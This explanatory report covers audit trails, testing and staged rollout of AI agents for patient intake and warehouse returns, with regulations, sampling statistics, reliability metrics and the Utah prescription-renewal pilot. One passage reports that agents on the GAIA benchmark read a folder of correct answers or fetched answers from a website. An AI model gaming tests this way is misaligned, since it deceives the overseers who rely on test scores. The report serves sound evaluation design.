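Title 21, Part 11 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) is more specific about audit trails but applies to fewer organisations. It dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require, for example in drug manufacturing or clinical trials. Systems must automatically record the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes such a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. The organisation must keep this trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval. Ordinary patient registration usually falls outside Part 11, but an agent that enrols patients in a drug trial may fall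 within it.

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. The Act prescribes specific log fields only for one kind of biometric identification. These include the database the system checked and the people who verified the result, which would also be sensible to record for a recall check or a patient match. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

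None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. Systems in use before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital should ask its vendor in writing whether a new model would count as a significant change.

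Patient intake may be high-risk, depending on what the agent decides. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that prioritises patients in an emergency department among its examples. An agent that only collects details and compares membership numbers probably isn't high-risk. The lifestyle-risk score is harder to classify, and it could also make the software a medical device.

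None of these laws appears to require an agent log for a warehouse that handles only drills. The European Commission's *Employment* examples exclude from the high-risk category a system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to problems, but include one that assigns shifts according to workers' performance. A returns agent is more like the parcel tracker, although it acts on its own findings. If the company used the agent's log to rate employees at the returns bench and had software assign their shifts based on those ratings, that software would probably be high-risk. FDA rules do require a warehouse that holds returned medicines for a drug manufacturer to record each return's lot number, reason and disposal, and Part 11 applies if that record is electronic.

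The law requires a drill warehouse to keep accounting records of its refunds, and data-protection law in Britain and the EU covers what it stores about customers and employees. Logging recall checks is also useful because, if a regulator accuses the warehouse of knowingly selling recalled goods, it can show which list it checked, when, and what the check found.

### Full logs and patient privacy

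A complete intake log is close to a second copy of the patient's record. It contains the insurer's replies and the patient's medications and alcohol use, and it may include the model's speculation about all of these. If each registration takes up 200 kilobytes, 2,000 a day add up to about 146 gigabytes a year (illustrative figures), which fits on a cheap disk. But every copy also has to be protected from theft and from staff who have no reason to read it. Because the log contains health information, the system holding it needs its own audit controls under HIPAA.

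Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an organisation collects, keeps and redacts evidence. But redaction can remove a field that an auditor needs. The list of rules helps here too, because the organisation can remove any field that no rule depends on and that nobody would need to trace an error.

The log doesn't need to copy data that another system reliably keeps. For example, if the health-record system keeps old versions, the log can note that the agent read version 12 of the allergy list. The log does need a copy of the insurer's reply, since the clinic can't count on the insurer to keep it.

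Other fields can be stored in a disguised form. For example, to show that two membership numbers matched, the log can store a keyed hash of each, calculated with a secret key that the log's readers don't have. If the hashes are equal, so are the numbers. An ordinary hash isn't safe because a four-digit number has only 10,000 possibilities, and anyone could hash them all to find the one that matches. Keyed hashes would show that 4471 and 4417 don't match, but readers couldn't tell from them that someone had swapped two digits.

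Removing an old entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a clinic that has to delete patient details later can encrypt each patient's details with a separate key and chain the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the clinic destroys the key, including any copies in backups. The details then become unreadable, but the chain remains valid.

Different fields in the log can be kept for different lengths of time. A clinic might keep raw responses for a year, and approvals and changes to the record for as long as the medical record itself, if the law allows. In Europe, the AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't override data-protection law, and the July amendment restates that the Act leaves that law intact. A clinic would struggle to justify keeping everything for ten years in case it proves useful.

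*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests future work on differential privacy for sensitive logs. This technique adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. A hospital group could use it to publish how often its agent made errors, but an auditor tracing one patient's registration would still need the exact entries.

However, that auditor doesn't need everyone else's entries. The clinic can open one case at a time, require a stated reason, and show names and diagnoses only when the question depends on them. It should also log who reads the log, since it is as much a breach for staff to look up a neighbour's registration there as in the health record.

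## Testing the agent on the organisation's own cases

An audit trail helps after a mistake has reached a patient or customer. To find mistakes earlier, an organisation can test the agent on its own past cases, using copies of its systems so that wrong refunds or registrations don't affect real payments or records. How much a good result proves depends on which cases the test includes and how many.

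### Building the test set

The first part of the test set is a random sample of past cases, which shows how often the agent would go wrong on ordinary work. A computer should draw it from a complete list, such as every registration in the past 12 months. A supervisor who picks "typical" cases will tend to choose tidy ones, and a sample from one week in June will miss the rush of returns after Christmas. A language model generated SOP-Bench's intake tasks, and Nandi and colleagues deliberately included borderline and failing cases, so the tasks aren't a random sample of any organisation's patients.

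A random sample contains few dangerous cases. If 50 in every 10,000 returned items are recalled or hazardous, as in the earlier illustration, a sample of 1,000 will include about five. The second part of the test set therefore consists of rare and dangerous cases chosen deliberately. A warehouse might include recalled serial numbers, swollen batteries, decoys and customers who own two identical drills. A clinic might include patients who share a name and a date of birth, allergies mentioned in passing, and insurance that ended the day before the visit. Staff should find some of these cases in complaints and incident reports, and can write others from the list of possible errors.

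The random cases and the chosen dangerous cases need separate scores, because a combined score depends on how many of each the test includes. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 1,000 random returns right, but only 80% of the dangerous ones. With 50 dangerous cases, the combined score is 97.1%. With 300, it is 93.8%, although the agent hasn't changed. Only the score on random cases predicts the error rate on an average day, but a random sample has too few dangerous cases to show how the agent handles them.

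Two people who know the procedure should each decide the correct answer to every case, working separately and without seeing what the agent or the original clerk did, and then discuss any differences. If they still disagree, the procedure probably has a gap, like the missing cutoff for lifestyle risk, and the correct answer may be to send the case to a person. Copying the clerk's decision would be quicker, but any mistakes the clerk made would then count as correct.

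Published tests also contain faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy and made the agents look less overconfident, because a confident right answer counts as overconfidence when the answer key is wrong.

The agent must not have access to the answers during the test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents on the GAIA benchmark had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases went straight to a website that hosted the answers. This could happen in a clinic if the copied health record still contained the finished registration. The testers have to restore each system to its state before the case began, including that day's recall list or insurer's reply.

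Developers also need to set some cases aside and not look at them until the final test. They can use the rest to improve the agent, but if they read its failures and adjust the prompt until those cases succeed, the score on those cases will overstate how well the agent does on new ones.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p and its errors on different cases are independent. The probability that it gets one case right is 1 − p, so the probability that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect score would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

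(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if the agent makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

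Claude 4.1 Opus could therefore have an error rate of about 3.3% despite its perfect score on SOP-Bench's 90 intake tasks, even if those tasks were a fair sample. At that rate, a group of clinics that registers 2,000 patients a day would have about 66 wrong registrations daily.

Each error in the test raises the number of cases needed. The third column shows how many cases it takes to establish an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

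| Errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.51 ÷ n | about 10,510 |

The organisation should choose n before it starts. Suppose it plans 3,000 cases, finds one error and then adds another 1,740 in the hope of finding no more. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 8%.

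A small test can also fail a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A larger test that permits a few errors would pass it more often.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Running 300 registrations ten times each doesn't provide 3,000 independent cases, because an agent that misreads a card once will probably misread it again. Testing the agent on 3,000 patients with the same insurer also reveals little about how it handles another insurer's replies.

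For dangerous items, the chosen part of the test set can save a great deal of work. The warehouse's limit was one recalled item restocked per 10,000 returns. Showing that the agent meets this limit with a random sample would take 30,000 returns without such an error. But if 50 in 10,000 returned items are dangerous, the agent stays within the limit as long as it misses no more than one in 50 of them, or 2%. By the rule of three, 150 different dangerous items without a miss are enough to show this. This depends on the figure of 50 in 10,000 being right and on the 150 items being similar to the dangerous ones that will arrive later. If all 150 come from one recall with clearly printed serial numbers, they may all test the same easy lookup.

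### Harms too rare to test for

A clinic may want a fatal mix-up to happen less than once in a million registrations. Testing for that would take three million cases without a fatal mix-up. Claude 4 Opus took about 102 seconds per intake in SOP-Bench's slower design, so 100 copies of the agent could finish in about five weeks. The obstacle is preparing the correct answers to score the agent against, because two experts spending five minutes each on every case would need 500,000 hours in total.

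Aircraft engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing, and with 10,000 copies the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Even if testers fixed faults as they found them, Butler and Finelli estimated from data on six programs that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

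Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run through them quickly in a test. A returns agent partly fits this exception. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test should lead someone to expect. If a system has run for time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

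t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. The same reasoning applies roughly to numbers of cases. An agent that has just registered 3,000 patients without error has about an even chance of registering the next 3,000 without error, and our group of clinics would register that many in a day and a half.

Someone who knows that the agent's developers are careful can reasonably be more optimistic, but most of that optimism comes from prior knowledge rather than the test. In one example, the system needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, an observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins.

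In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test software and the answer key could be trusted. They also denied having set a universal limit on what tests can show, such as 1 in 10,000, though others often credited them with one. How much a test can show depends on the system. A language model could now play three million patients cheaply, but if it never plays one who confuses two medicines, the clinic will learn nothing about how the agent handles that mistake.

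For the rarest harms, an organisation has to make the error difficult to commit. The harness can include a rule that compares a serial number with the recall list, which is short enough for someone to read line by line. A clinician can be required to approve any change to an allergy record before the agent makes it. Tests that deliberately introduce a mistake can show whether these safeguards work, and they need far fewer cases than waiting for the agent to make a rare mistake by itself.

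### The Princeton reliability metrics

An error count doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow, or handle the request correctly if the customer phrased it differently. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of behaviour with 12 metrics in four groups. The main formulas are below.

| Group | Formula | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs on that task that succeed | The same case succeeds in some runs and fails in others |
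| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | The agent depends on familiar wording, formats or working tools |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure | The agent's confidence is a poor guide to its results |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) | The agent breaks rules often, or badly |

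If an agent runs a task five times and succeeds every time, it scores 1 for consistency. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is designed not to measure accuracy. A buyer who looked only at consistency could therefore choose an agent that fails every time.

The consistency group also compares the agent's steps between runs. The researchers count how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run into another, and divide by the length of the longer run. They found that agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. In patient intake, it makes no difference whether the agent checks the pharmacy or the insurance first, but in a return, restocking the drill before checking the recall list is dangerous even if the check then finds nothing.

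The safety formula weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and the most serious at 1. An agent that caused a catastrophe in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a hard limit. In the tracker's table, one agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and still scored 0.97 for safety. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, so a warehouse has good reason to test refunds heavily.

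Princeton's main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy across the 15 models. The least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate got 80.0% right and scored 0.85. Some of this contrast comes from the scales, since the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room for improvement. Consistency is better evidence because it had plenty of room to improve and still improved slowly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

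The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker has no results yet for the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models, so an organisation that plans to use one of them will have to run its own reliability tests.

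The organisation should test the agent with the settings it will use in practice. Where they could, the researchers turned off the randomness in how models choose words, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be with normal settings. The final version of the paper corrects the consistency formula. The earlier formula scored any task whose runs didn't all agree as zero, so the consistency figures in the earlier version are too low.

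### Repeating, rewording and breaking things

The warehouse and the clinics can use three of these tests. The simplest is to run perhaps 200 of the cases five times each. A case with mixed results deserves a close look, even if the agent succeeded four times out of five, because a customer could get the failed result.

The second test is to reword the requests without changing their meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with the typing errors, abbreviations and fragments that real people produce. Rewording separated the models more clearly than broken tools did. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. At the returns bench, "I opened the drill, it works, and I would like a refund" might become "drill opened, works fine, refund pls". At intake, "I am allergic to penicillin" might become "cant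 have penicilin, allergic". An expert should read the new versions, because "penicillin upsets my stomach" could describe a side effect rather than an allergy and so has a different correct answer.

Fault injection, the third test, means making tools fail on purpose. In the Princeton results, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95, but these scores are weak evidence of how agents handle silent failures, which caused far more trouble in the experiments described earlier. Timeouts, server errors, refused requests and lost connections made up 90% of the planted faults, and all of these produce obvious errors. The test software also retried failed calls. If the experiments ran as the published pseudocode is written, retries cleared about nine in ten planted faults before the agent saw them, and only about 2% of all calls returned a planted fault to the agent.

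An organisation can take cases the agent normally gets right and add the faults it fears most, so that any failure is due to the added fault.

| Planted fault | The case passes if |
|---|---|
| The £80 refund goes through, but the confirmation never arrives | The customer receives £80 once |
| The order system returns the order for a different serial number | No refund goes out until the numbers match |
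| The recall list is a week old | The drill stays off the shelf |
| The health record returns only ten of a patient's 14 medicines | The agent gets the rest or hands the case over |
| The insurer starts writing 3 April as 04/03 | The agent uses the right date or asks |
| The program that compares membership numbers crashes | The registration waits |

The testers should note whether the agent or the harness prevented each error. If the harness blocked the old recall list every time and the agent never noticed that the list was old, the safety of the drill's next buyer depends entirely on one rule and its daily test.

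### Choosing who grades the results

Exact grading uses code to compare the final records with the answer key. It suits refund amounts, membership numbers and registration statuses, and it gives the same result every time. Code can also search the log for required steps, such as a recall check before restocking, which catches some corrupt successes. It can't determine whether a message misled a patient.

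Experts can judge this, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. As in the comparison with staff, they shouldn't know who did the work. They should review the cases where the agent's result differs from the clerk's, and a random sample of those where the two agree. Reviewing only the differences would save time but miss every mistake that both made, such as accepting the mistyped 4417.

A language model can read thousands of conversations cheaply. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and rate violations, and they list its own reliability among the study's limitations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no side effects to ask how thorough the search was. The rule of three can take this into account. If the judge catches a share s of all errors, a clean result from n cases gives an upper limit of

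3 ÷ (s × n)

If a judge catches 80% of errors, 3,000 cases without a reported error show only that the agent's error rate is below about 1 in 800. To measure the share of errors the judge catches, experts have to plant known errors, as they would to test human reviewers, or read conversations that the judge has passed.

The graders also need a rule for cases the agent hands to a person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts abstaining or escalating as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. That is sensible, but an agent that escalated every case would then pass, so the test also needs a minimum share of cases that the agent must complete itself.

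### Setting limits before the run

The organisation should write down its acceptance limits before anyone sees a result. Afterwards, people can find an excuse for any error, such as a blurred photograph or the claim that a clerk would have made the same mistake. The excuse may be true, but the error still counts because the test measures what would happen to the patient. If the clinics want to know how clerks would do, they can give some clerks the same test.

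Each severity class has its own limit, and the agent must meet all of them. The upper 95% confidence bound on the rate must be within the limit, because a low observed rate could be luck. The following results for patient intake are illustrative.

| What the clinics measured | Cases | Acceptance limit | Result | 95% upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient matched or allergy omitted | 3,000 random | 0.1% | 0 errors | 0.1% | Pass |
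| Wrong patient matched | 600 chosen, with similar names | 1% | 0 errors | 0.5% | Pass |
| Allergy omitted | 600 chosen, with an allergy mentioned in passing | 1% | 2 errors | 1.05% | **Fail** |
| Valid insurance rejected | 3,000 random | 1% | 14 errors | 0.73% | Pass |
| Harmless field misspelt | 3,000 random | 3% | 61 errors | 2.5% | Pass |
| Coverage | 3,000 random | At least 80% | 88% finished | Not applicable | Pass |

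The agent fails the test, although it was right on about 97.5% of the random cases and made no dangerous error on them. It would have passed if the test had left out the chosen cases. Few patients mention an allergy in passing, and the random sample probably contained too few of them to reveal the problem.

Two errors in 600 cases are too many to approve the agent, even though that rate, 0.33%, is a third of the limit. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make two or fewer errors in 600 cases about 6% of the time, and the clinics had agreed to accept no more than a 5% risk of approving such an agent. The result is close, and a larger test might well show that the agent is good enough. The clinics can run one, but they shouldn't change the limit to fit the result.

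They could also correct the fault, perhaps by having the harness send every mention of an allergy to a clinician. Pan and colleagues say that any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow requires a new test of whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can make software worse, with no limit on how much worse. The corrected agent therefore needs 600 new allergy cases and a repeat of the random part of the test, in case the change has broken something else or sent too many patients to staff.

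Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The clinics should keep the results of every attempt, so that whoever approves the agent knows how many attempts it took to pass.

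## Introducing the agent in stages and watching it in use

An agent that passes these tests has only worked on old cases in copied systems. In live use it has to deal with patients who answer unexpectedly, insurers' portals that go down for an afternoon, and employees who change how they work because of the agent. Live use also produces new figures, and some that sound impressive may give no information about errors.

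Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina piloted a voice agent from Ellipsis Health and is now extending it to all eight of its locations, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). The agent collects details from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. Triage nurses decide how urgently a caller needs care, and *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agent cut the share of calls routed directly to them from 75% to 26% in the pilot. The article also gives a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

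None of these figures counts urgent cases the agent missed. About 490 of every 1,000 calls would once have gone straight to a nurse but no longer do. Suppose five of those callers have a fever during chemotherapy. The routing figure would be almost the same if the agent alerted a nurse about all five or if it booked them all appointments for next week. Yesil, a physician, warns that a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in these patients and that fewer calls to nurses don't prove that decisions are safer. To count the missed cases, nurses would have to listen to a random sample of the calls the agent handled, and someone would have to check which of those callers needed emergency care in the following days. A hospital considering the product should ask Duke for the results of both checks.

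In Post & Parcel's report on the robots sorting returns in Greven and Świebodzin, a CEVA manager promises faster classification and less manual handling. A warehouse would also want to know how many items went to the wrong place.

### Four stages

An organisation can limit the harm from unexpected errors by giving the agent more freedom in stages. The conditions in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | Before it begins | What it can reveal for the first time | Before moving on |
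|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent has passed its tests | How it copes with live data, outages and today's mix of cases | 20 working days with every severity class within its limit |
| Suggestions that staff approve | The harness blocks every change that lacks an approval | How patients respond to its questions, and whether its changes reach other systems correctly | Limits still met, and reviewers catch 90% of planted errors |
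| Independent work on low-severity cases | Audits, stop rules and a manual fallback are ready | What happens to errors that nobody reviews | Three months of audits and delayed outcomes within the limits |
| Wider use | The agent has completed shadow running at the new site or on the new product | Whether the results hold elsewhere | Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs |

In shadow running, the agent processes real cases, but the harness only logs the refund or registration it would have made. This is the first chance to see how the agent handles an insurer's portal at nine on a Monday morning. Some errors can't appear yet, such as paying a refund twice, because the agent doesn't pay any refunds. It also can't ask a patient follow-up questions, because the patient is talking to a clerk. If the clerk didn't ask about allergies, the agent won't have that information.

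The clerks may also work more carefully during the comparison. Suppose they normally make errors in 1% of registrations but in only 0.5% while they are being compared with the agent (again, illustrative figures). An agent with an error rate of 0.8% would then look worse than the clerks, even though it makes fewer errors than they normally do. The clinics can avoid this by measuring staff errors in registrations from before the clerks knew about the comparison. Clerks also shouldn't see the agent's results during shadow running, because they may copy them.

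The rate at which staff approve suggestions can be a poor measure of the agent's accuracy. Reviewers tend to accept what they see, and an employee may correct a suggestion without recording the change. Some will do the difficult cases by hand, so the agent's record contains only easy ones. To measure how much seeing a suggestion influences staff, the harness can hide it in a random tenth of cases until the employee has decided. If staff accept 98% of visible suggestions but reach the same decision as the agent in only 93% of the hidden cases, seeing the suggestion probably changes about five decisions in 100. An expert can then check whether those changes were improvements.

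The agent should first work independently on tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. In the warehouse, these might be refunds for undamaged goods without batteries. At intake, the agent might update addresses and register patients for routine visits when every check passes. Even a low error limit can permit a lot of harm at high volume. The clinics accepted an error rate of up to 0.1% for wrong matches and omitted allergies. If the agent finishes 1,760 of 2,000 registrations a day, that limit permits nearly two such errors daily. If the agent only just meets the limit, a person still needs to approve the cases where these errors can happen.

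Earlier results may not apply if wider use brings in different kinds of cases. A clinic that treats many recent immigrants may see more names that staff have transliterated in several ways, and a warehouse that adds lawnmowers has new hazards to check. Each extension should start with shadow running, though a site similar to earlier ones may need only a week or two.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

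Utah is introducing Doctronic's chatbot in stages. The chatbot has renewed existing prescriptions there since January 2026, under an agreement that waives some state rules. It can renew about 190 common drugs, but not controlled ones. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the chatbot issues them. In the third, clinicians review only a random sample. Doctronic has to show consistent safety before moving to each new phase.

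Accounts differ on how many cases each phase includes. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second of 1,000, in which reviewers check every renewal afterwards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also mentions 250 patients, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewers check only a 10% sample in phase two. The number reviewed matters because finding no serious errors in 1,000 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.3%, while finding none in 100 would put it at about 3%.

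The state published the first five months of results in May. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Axios reported that Doctronic's own data had shown agreement with doctors in more than 99% of cases before the launch. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a clinic that had planned for disagreement in fewer than 1% of cases would have had to follow up at least nine times as many cases as it expected.

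A second doctor looked at the disputed renewals, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two doctors approved. Fierce Healthcare describes a second review only for renewals the first doctor had not approved, so that review could only raise the figure from 91%. A second look at some approved renewals might have found ones the first doctor should have questioned. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, puts the result more favourably, saying that reviewers agree with the chatbot as often as with each other. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent evaluation.

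The doctors also based their decisions on what the chatbot had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Doctronic can see which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but that this record doesn't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or hospital notes. A drug that a hospital stopped last week may still look like an active prescription, so the chatbot and the doctor could make the same mistake.

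The state office decided not to require access to patients' full health records. It argued that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions with limited information, and that a strict rule would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. But it conceded in the same memorandum that missing history matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot targets. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document the reasons when they decline.

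About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its chatbot's disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a doctor had authorised every renewal, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the chatbot and the doctor together and shouldn't be used to estimate what the chatbot would do alone. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. About seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one.

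Some of the strongest objections came from people who joined the discussion late. The Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that board members learned of the programme from the news and that 11 of them asked the state to halt it. In May, the state office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that the chatbot ask about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and send any patient who reports a warning sign to a doctor. A clinic could get this kind of advice before shadow running by showing the list of planned cases to the clinicians who treat those patients.

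The results may also not apply to patients who never use the service. People choose to visit Doctronic's website, and according to the memorandum, nobody knows how they differ from other patients. The clinics could avoid this problem in their own trial by having the harness assign eligible patients at random to the agent or a clerk. Random assignment would also separate the agent's effect from that of a change of season or a new insurance contract, which a comparison of this month with last month can't do. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* describes plans for larger tests of clinical agents, in heart-failure care at sites across the United States.

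### Auditing completed cases

Once the agent works alone, random checks of its completed cases become a regular audit. A simple random sample would contain few of the riskiest cases, as with the test set, so the auditors can check a larger share of those cases and then correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent completes 35,200 registrations in 20 working days. In 1,200 of them, the patient shares a full name with someone else on file. The auditors randomly pick 400 of these and 600 of the others.

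| | Patients who share a name | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed registrations | 1,200 | 34,000 | 35,200 |
| Audited | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Error rate in the audit | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Estimated errors in all completed registrations | 48 | 170 | 218 |

The audit's overall rate of 1.9% is misleading, because 40% of the sample comes from a group that makes up only 3% of patients. To estimate the true rate, the auditors multiply each group's error rate by the size of the group and divide the total by the number of completed registrations:

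Estimated error rate = (N₁ × e₁ ÷ n₁ + N₂ × e₂ ÷ n₂) ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

Here N is the number of completed registrations in a group, n the number audited and e the number of errors found. The estimate is 218 ÷ 35,200, or about 0.6%, which is less than a third of the uncorrected figure.

This estimate is rough because three errors in 600 registrations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The 170 errors estimated among other patients could therefore be anywhere from about 35 to almost 500. If the clinics want a more precise overall rate, they should audit more of these ordinary registrations. Auditing more patients who share a name would hardly help, because they contribute so little to the total.

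A precise overall error rate is less useful for severe errors. Suppose the 16 errors found among patients who share a name were all misspelt fields rather than wrong matches. If there were seven wrong matches among the 1,200 registrations, checking a random third would still miss all seven about 6% of the time. The clinics therefore couldn't rule out that seven patients had someone else's history. At six minutes each, auditors could check all of the roughly 60 such registrations a day in six hours. That would remove the sampling uncertainty, though auditors could still overlook an error.

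Cases from complaints belong in a separate list. People reported them because something had gone wrong, so adding them to the random sample would make the agent look worse than it is. A complaint can still reveal a type of error that the auditors should start looking for.

### Escalation rates and delayed outcomes

Audits take time, but the harness can count escalations every hour. If the agent normally escalates 12% of 2,000 daily intakes, and only chance affects the count, the daily total will almost always fall between about 195 and 285. Mondays and holidays will add some variation. A jump well above this range probably means a broken tool or an unusual group of patients.

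A fall in escalations is more welcome than a rise but can be more dangerous. If escalations drop from 240 to 120 a day, the insurer may have cleaned up its data, or the agent may have stopped detecting mismatched numbers. Someone should read a sample of completed cases that would have triggered an escalation the month before. A fall in blocked actions should be checked too. If the recall rule usually blocks a drill or two each month but blocks none for a quarter, the warehouse should find out why.

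Some errors only become visible outside the clinic or warehouse. When an insurer rejects a claim because the membership number is wrong, it finds a mistake that the auditors may have missed. The clinics should link each rejected claim to its registration and count it under the registration date. Otherwise, claims from patients whom clerks registered earlier will distort the results for the agent's first month of independent work.

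The clinics also have to compare registrations of the same age. If insurers take up to 60 days to reject a claim, a claim from a two-week-old registration could still be rejected. A fair comparison would use the share of claims rejected within 60 days of registration, for the agent and for clerks. The table therefore requires three months before the agent moves beyond low-severity cases. For the warehouse, similar signals include open-box drills that come back a second time, disputed card payments, and items the stock system lists but nobody can find. A returned drill may have broken, so an employee should check whether the first grade was wrong.

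### Changes count as new releases

A release is a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, harness rules and written procedure. Changing any part creates a new release, and the amount of retesting depends on the change. Correcting an opening time in a message may need only a quick check, but a new model needs the full test set and a period of shadow running, since newer models sometimes do worse in an old harness.

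Small technical settings can also affect results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, reports research by Gupta and Chaturvedi at Amazon in which timeouts, network speed and server reliability moved benchmark scores by 5 to 10 percentage points with no change to the model. The researchers also found that many improvements depend on the quirks of one model version and disappear with the next. If the IT department shortens a timeout from 30 seconds to five, the returns agent may start to have lookup failures that never occurred in testing.

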